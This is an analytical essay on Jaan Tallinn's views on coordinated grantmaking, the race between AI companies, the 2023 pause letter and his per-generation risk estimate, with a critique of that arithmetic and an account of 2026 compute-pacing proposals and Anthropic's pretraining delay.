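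A program then calculates the final allocations by simulating the grants in steps of $1,000. At each step, a simulated funder picks the recommender with the best claim to the money. That simulated recommender passes it to the applicant where it would do the most good, given what every applicant has received so far.

In an example with invented numbers, one funder has $4,000, and two recommenders, Ada and Ben, have rated a research group and a software project. The funder gives a score of 10 to the first $1,000 that Ada directs and 7 to the first $1,000 that Ben directs, and each person's score falls by 2 for every $1,000 they have already directed. Ada gives the research group's first $1,000 a score of 9, which falls by 4 each time the group receives $1,000. She gives the software project's first $1,000 a score of 7, which falls by 1 each time the project receives $1,000. Ben's scores work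 the same way, starting at 6 and falling by 1 for the research group, and starting at 8 and falling by 5 for the software project.

| Step | Funder's scores | Who directs the $1,000 | Value to research group | Value to software project | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada 10, Ben 7 | Ada | 9 | 7 | Research group |
| 2 | Ada 8, Ben 7 | Ada | 5 | 7 | Software project |
| 3 | Ada 6, Ben 7 | Ben | 5 | 3 | Research group |
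| 4 | Ada 6, Ben 5 | Ada | 1 | 6 | Software project |

Both applicants end up with $2,000. Ben liked the software project best and would have funded it if he had gone first. By step 3 Ada had already covered the part he cared about most, so he sent his $1,000 to the research group. If the two of them had made their grants separately, they might have paid for the same thing twice. (The example uses straight lines, which take two numbers each instead of three.)

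Recommenders rate the applicants without knowing how much money the funders will bring. Tallinn says this forces them to be honest and give ratings that make sense for any budget. If Ben knew that he would direct exactly $1,000, he would have little reason to think about what a fifth or a tenth would achieve. Recommenders also have to explain themselves clearly, because funders can refuse to fund a recommender who is doing a bad job.

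The method still leaves some room for tactics. If Ben expects Ada to support the research group anyway, he can give it a low score and send his own share to a favourite. Having to defend that score in a recorded discussion should discourage him, but it also means the method favours people who argue well.

### Software as a target for giving

Tallinn told Perry that investing is in some ways easier than giving, because investors can judge a company by its revenue and product. A donor who pays for research often can't tell what would have happened without the grant. Tallinn was therefore becoming keen on charitable projects that write software, since a donor can see whether the product exists and measure its usefulness. He wanted to fund only software that companies have no incentive to make, so he could be fairly sure it would not have existed without the grant.

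The displacement argument for investing reverses when Tallinn makes grants. He hopes that someone else would have made his investments, because then he hasn't accelerated anything, but that nobody else would have funded his grants, because otherwise he has achieved little. In both cases he has to guess what other people would have done, and he likes software partly because it makes the guess easier.

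Perry objected that some "squishy", hard-to-measure things seem really important. Tallinn agreed, and said that software was one avenue among several and that he would not stop his other giving. He was attracted by the feedback, which lets a donor learn from each grant and make better ones. But a program can have many users without making human extinction any less likely, so the feedback may be about the wrong thing. His first cheque to Yudkowsky's institute would have been hard to justify by any measure available in 2009.

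## The race between AI companies and the case for a pause

People used to ask Tallinn why nobody could just turn AI off if it frightened him. In the 2021 Future of Life Institute episode, he answered by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, which people also fear but countries can't simply do away with while they compete with one another. He saw AI as the same kind of coordination problem and told Perry that people were increasingly "slaves to game theory" in it. The comparison may even understate the pressure on AI companies, because a company has to release models to earn money from them, while a country can deter its rivals without launching its missiles.

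Competition also shortens the time left to solve alignment. Tallinn counted that time in computing cycles, which faster chips and larger data centres use up sooner. A race that draws money into chips therefore brings the deadline closer, even if nobody learns anything new about building AI.

Tallinn's remedy in 2021 was to build friendships between researchers in different countries. He thought cooperation between institutions was much harder to create than cooperation between people, but could grow out of these friendships. He considered himself well placed to help, as an Estonian living between Beijing and New York, and he made sure the engineers he met talked to one another. He also hoped that AI companies would form a coalition and publicly refuse to make money by manipulating people. At the time, he thought work inside the companies was more productive than a public campaign.

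### Anthropic's reason for joining the race

By April 2023 Tallinn was publicly calling for the leading American companies to stop training larger models. He told The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were running the most dangerous experiments. If the world couldn't constrain such experiments, he said, "we're just going to die".

Tallinn referred Labenz to an early 2022 episode of the FLI podcast in which two of Anthropic's founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, explained why the company trains frontier models and does its alignment research on them. Some abilities appear only in the most capable models, so researchers who have only older models can't study those abilities. More capable models are also easier to work with, because people can give them instructions in ordinary language.

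Tallinn said this made a lot of sense and called it "a genuine dilemma". He replied that each new model puts everyone at risk, so the company has to ask how many more it can safely train. The danger begins in pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, when a model learns from a very large body of data and its developers have little control over what it becomes. Someone could also steal the finished model. He didn't think people had given this trade-off enough thought.

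Labenz pointed out that Anthropic seemed to assume others would build the next model anyway. If everyone stopped, safety researchers could study the models they already had without falling behind. Tallinn agreed that this reasoning was one plausible explanation of the company's behaviour. A general pause would remove most of Anthropic's reason to hurry, although someone would eventually have to train a new model to find out what it was like.

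### A 1 to 50 percent risk per generation

Tallinn put the chance of a life-ending disaster at 1 to 50 percent for each tenfold increase in training compute, which he called a generation. He thought these increases happened every 6 to 18 months. He reduced the range to a single figure of about 7 percent by taking its geometric mean, the square root of 0.01 × 0.5. He concluded that after five or six more generations "we are more likely dead than not".

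That doesn't follow from 7 percent. If the risk is the same for each generation, the chance of surviving is 0.93 raised to the number of generations. This gives 70 percent after five generations and 65 percent after six, so the chance of disaster is 30 to 35 percent. It passes half after ten generations.

The ordinary average supports his conclusion better than the geometric mean does. The geometric mean is the middle of a range on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 2 percent is as big a step as going from 25 to 50. But someone who is unsure of the risk should use the ordinary average of the possible values, which is higher because the large values raise it. If the probability is spread evenly on the logarithmic scale from 1 to 50 percent, the average is (0.50 − 0.01) / ln(0.50 / 0.01), or about 12.5 percent.

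The total then depends on what Tallinn is unsure about. Each generation might carry its own risk, drawn separately from the range, or all generations might share one fixed but unknown risk. The total is lower if they share one, because the danger is concentrated in the possible worlds where the risk is high. In those worlds, later generations add less to the total, since people are more likely to be dead already.

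| Assumption | Average risk per generation | Disaster within five generations | Disaster within six generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is exactly 7 percent | 7% | 30% | 35% |
| One fixed but unknown risk | 12.5% | 40% | 43% |
| New risk drawn each time | 12.5% | 49% | 55% |

Tallinn is probably unsure both whether his basic arguments about alignment are right, which affects every generation, and how dangerous a particular model is, which varies. His range therefore implies a chance of roughly 43 to 55 percent over six generations. That is close to what he said, although his 7 percent doesn't produce it.

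Tallinn didn't explain where the range came from, which is a bigger weakness than the arithmetic. A constant risk per generation also fits badly with his view that models become more dangerous as they become more capable.

Labenz asked whether humanity had just survived a 7 percent risk with GPT-4. Tallinn wanted to say no but suspected that hindsight was influencing his answer. He said it would have been unreasonable, given what he knew beforehand, to put the risk below 1 percent.

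People have also survived every later model, but this is only weak evidence against him. The chance of surviving three generations is 97 percent if each carries a 1 percent risk, and 80 percent if each carries a 7 percent risk. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely should be only about 55 percent confident in the lower one after surviving all three. Survival is strong evidence against the top of Tallinn's range, since at 50 percent the chance of surviving three generations is one in eight.

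Counting new models may also overstate the number of generations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. If so, those Claude models were less than one of Tallinn's generations beyond GPT-4.

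### Why the pause letter asked for six months

The idea for the letter came up on an FLI call on 21 March 2023. Tallinn and his colleagues had seen prominent writers worry about AI in public and heard similar worries in private, including from people at the AI companies. They wanted to make these worries common knowledge, so that people would know that others were worried and know that the others knew it too. A researcher who would like to slow down has little reason to speak up if everyone else seems content.

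The letter largely achieved this. FLI's earlier open letters had drawn about a thousand signatures or fewer, while Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) lists 31,810. But the haste let some false names onto the early list, as the Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

Tallinn also wanted to settle the question of timing. He told Labenz that AI companies had said sensible things about the need for caution and coordination but had never given a date. The letter quotes an OpenAI statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and states that "that point is now".

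The drafters added the six-month limit to the letter, removed it and then restored it, persuaded that a short pause would show that pausing is possible. Tallinn also thought that refusing six months would be more telling than refusing an indefinite pause, because if companies refused an indefinite pause, people could say they would have accepted six months. But a company might also refuse because it doubts that its rivals would stop, so a refusal doesn't show that it would reject a pause binding everyone.

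In April 2026 Tallinn gave Manifold a slightly different reason for the letter, which was to make it clear that no pause is feasible without government. The letter did ask governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. But in April 2023 he thought the letter might lead to an actual pause, with "double digit uncertainties both ways", so hindsight probably influenced his later explanation.

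### China, the missing plan and voluntary restraint

The most common objection was that China would go ahead while American companies waited. Tallinn answered that China did not seem to be in the race, at least not as intensely as the American companies, and that its government was unlikely to let a company release something it couldn't control. FLI added that six months was too short for others to catch up. But Tallinn expected this to change, and said that international agreements on compute would become increasingly important in two years or more.

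He was right to put a time limit on his answer. Dario Amodei wrote in a November 2026 essay that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-month halt in the United States alone could now use up at least half of that lead. China's government may well be stricter with its companies, but that did not keep them out of the race.

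Tallinn also guessed that about a dozen groups would be able to train a GPT-5-type model within two years, though he admitted he was pulling the number out of thin air. It was a good guess. By April 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, had all trained models that roughly matched or surpassed the original GPT-4, and a few other companies had the money and chips to try.

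Other critics said the letter offered no plan for what to do during the pause. Tallinn thought people would learn a lot just from living with GPT-4 for six months. Researchers could also work on interpretability, where Neel Nanda had published a list of 200 open problems. Tallinn was also interested in work at the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley on testing what models can do. He wondered whether developers could run such tests throughout training, instead of finding out at the end what they had made.

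Labenz pressed Tallinn on what would make him comfortable ending the pause. Tallinn said the risk didn't have to be zero, since a comet could always hit the planet, but he named no acceptable level. When Labenz said people saw no path to safety, Tallinn replied, "Sorry, humanity. You have cancer." He said the prognosis was bad but not hopeless, and that the future would be amazing if people survived.

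That leaves the end of the pause undefined, but a pause could be worthwhile without a complete plan. By Tallinn's figures, research that cut the risk of the next generation from 7 to 6 percent would save about 80 million lives in expectation. This argument depends on his estimate. FLI later set conditions for a different demand in its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 134,015 signatures. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

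Another weakness was that the letter first asked companies to restrain themselves. Tallinn proposed that governments control large training runs. He again compared AI with nuclear weapons, which are easiest to control during uranium enrichment because it takes a lot of energy and is hard to hide. Once the uranium is enriched, stopping its spread is harder. Pretraining likewise takes a lot of power and happens in a few large data centres, while a finished model is easy to copy. He considered American export controls on chips a useful start.

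Tallinn knew this wouldn't work forever. He cited Yudkowsky's "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a half-serious rule that the intelligence needed to destroy the world keeps falling as computing gets cheaper. He expected to worry more about hackers stealing models if a pause succeeded, but thought that without one a big company would destroy the world first.

### What happened after the letter

The companies did not pause for six months, and compute became a less reliable guide to what their models could do. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

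Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to the growth in capabilities in recent years, which further weakens Tallinn's approach. If so, a legal limit on training operations becomes less restrictive every year, because companies can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Tallinn's estimate of risk has the same problem, since a model can become much more dangerous without a tenfold increase in compute.

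But compute still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many new algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs, so some of the progress that people credit to algorithms also depends on compute. Governments could limit how companies use their chips rather than how large each training run is. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15 percent cap on the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking compliance. They roughly estimate that this would delay runaway self-improvement by a year.

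OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested measuring pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text. Companies would agree on limits and not cross one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, but Kaplan notes that it doesn't measure what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks such as writing code.

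In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Some of them were people Tallinn had wanted to persuade. Their request is close to what he had hoped for in 2021, that coordination would grow out of researchers' own concern, though nothing shows that his ties with them caused it.

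In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was advancing so fast that work on its risks needed time to keep up. Parekh (2026) reported in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Amodei then announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company now required a higher standard than it had reached, the kind of stopping rule Tallinn found missing in 2023. But Amodei still called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

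The delay probably did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone them by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime. Lifland favours stopping AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China.

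Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model in their own AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on one group's assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development, but they suggest that short waits by companies would gain much less time than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for.

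### Tallinn's view of the race in 2026

Tallinn last discussed the race at length in April 2026, on Manifold, before most of these events. He described a "cutthroat race" with four players. He said the AI companies have little free will because they must keep releasing the best model they can to attract revenue and investment. He considered the American government the most powerful player, but said much of its economic advantage comes from those companies. He found the Chinese government's statements reasonable but didn't know what lay behind them. The rest of the world, he said, has most of the people and resources but is "asleep at the wheel".

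Tallinn did not think one company could end the race by slowing down, because it would drop out while the others went on. But he saw Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model that spring as the first serious sign that companies could restrain themselves, and hoped it would ease the pressure on the rest. He was also encouraged that Amodei and Hassabis had both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January. The response to Amodei's essay in September partly supported this hope, although the companies have agreed on the need to slow down more readily than on how to do it.

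Tallinn now puts more effort into creating public demand for rules, because his attempts to persuade legislators had made little progress with the current American administration. He said most people in the West think AI is bad but don't mention it when asked what is bad in the world. He cited human cloning as proof that societies can turn down a profitable technology, and efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons as proof that hard work can contain a dangerous one. Both are easier cases, as he partly admitted, because neither technology earned nearly as much money as AI.

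Tallinn avoids giving an overall probability of disaster because he doesn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. But he told Manifold that if he stopped working on AI risk and spent his time dancing, humanity would be "like 80, 80% doomed or something".
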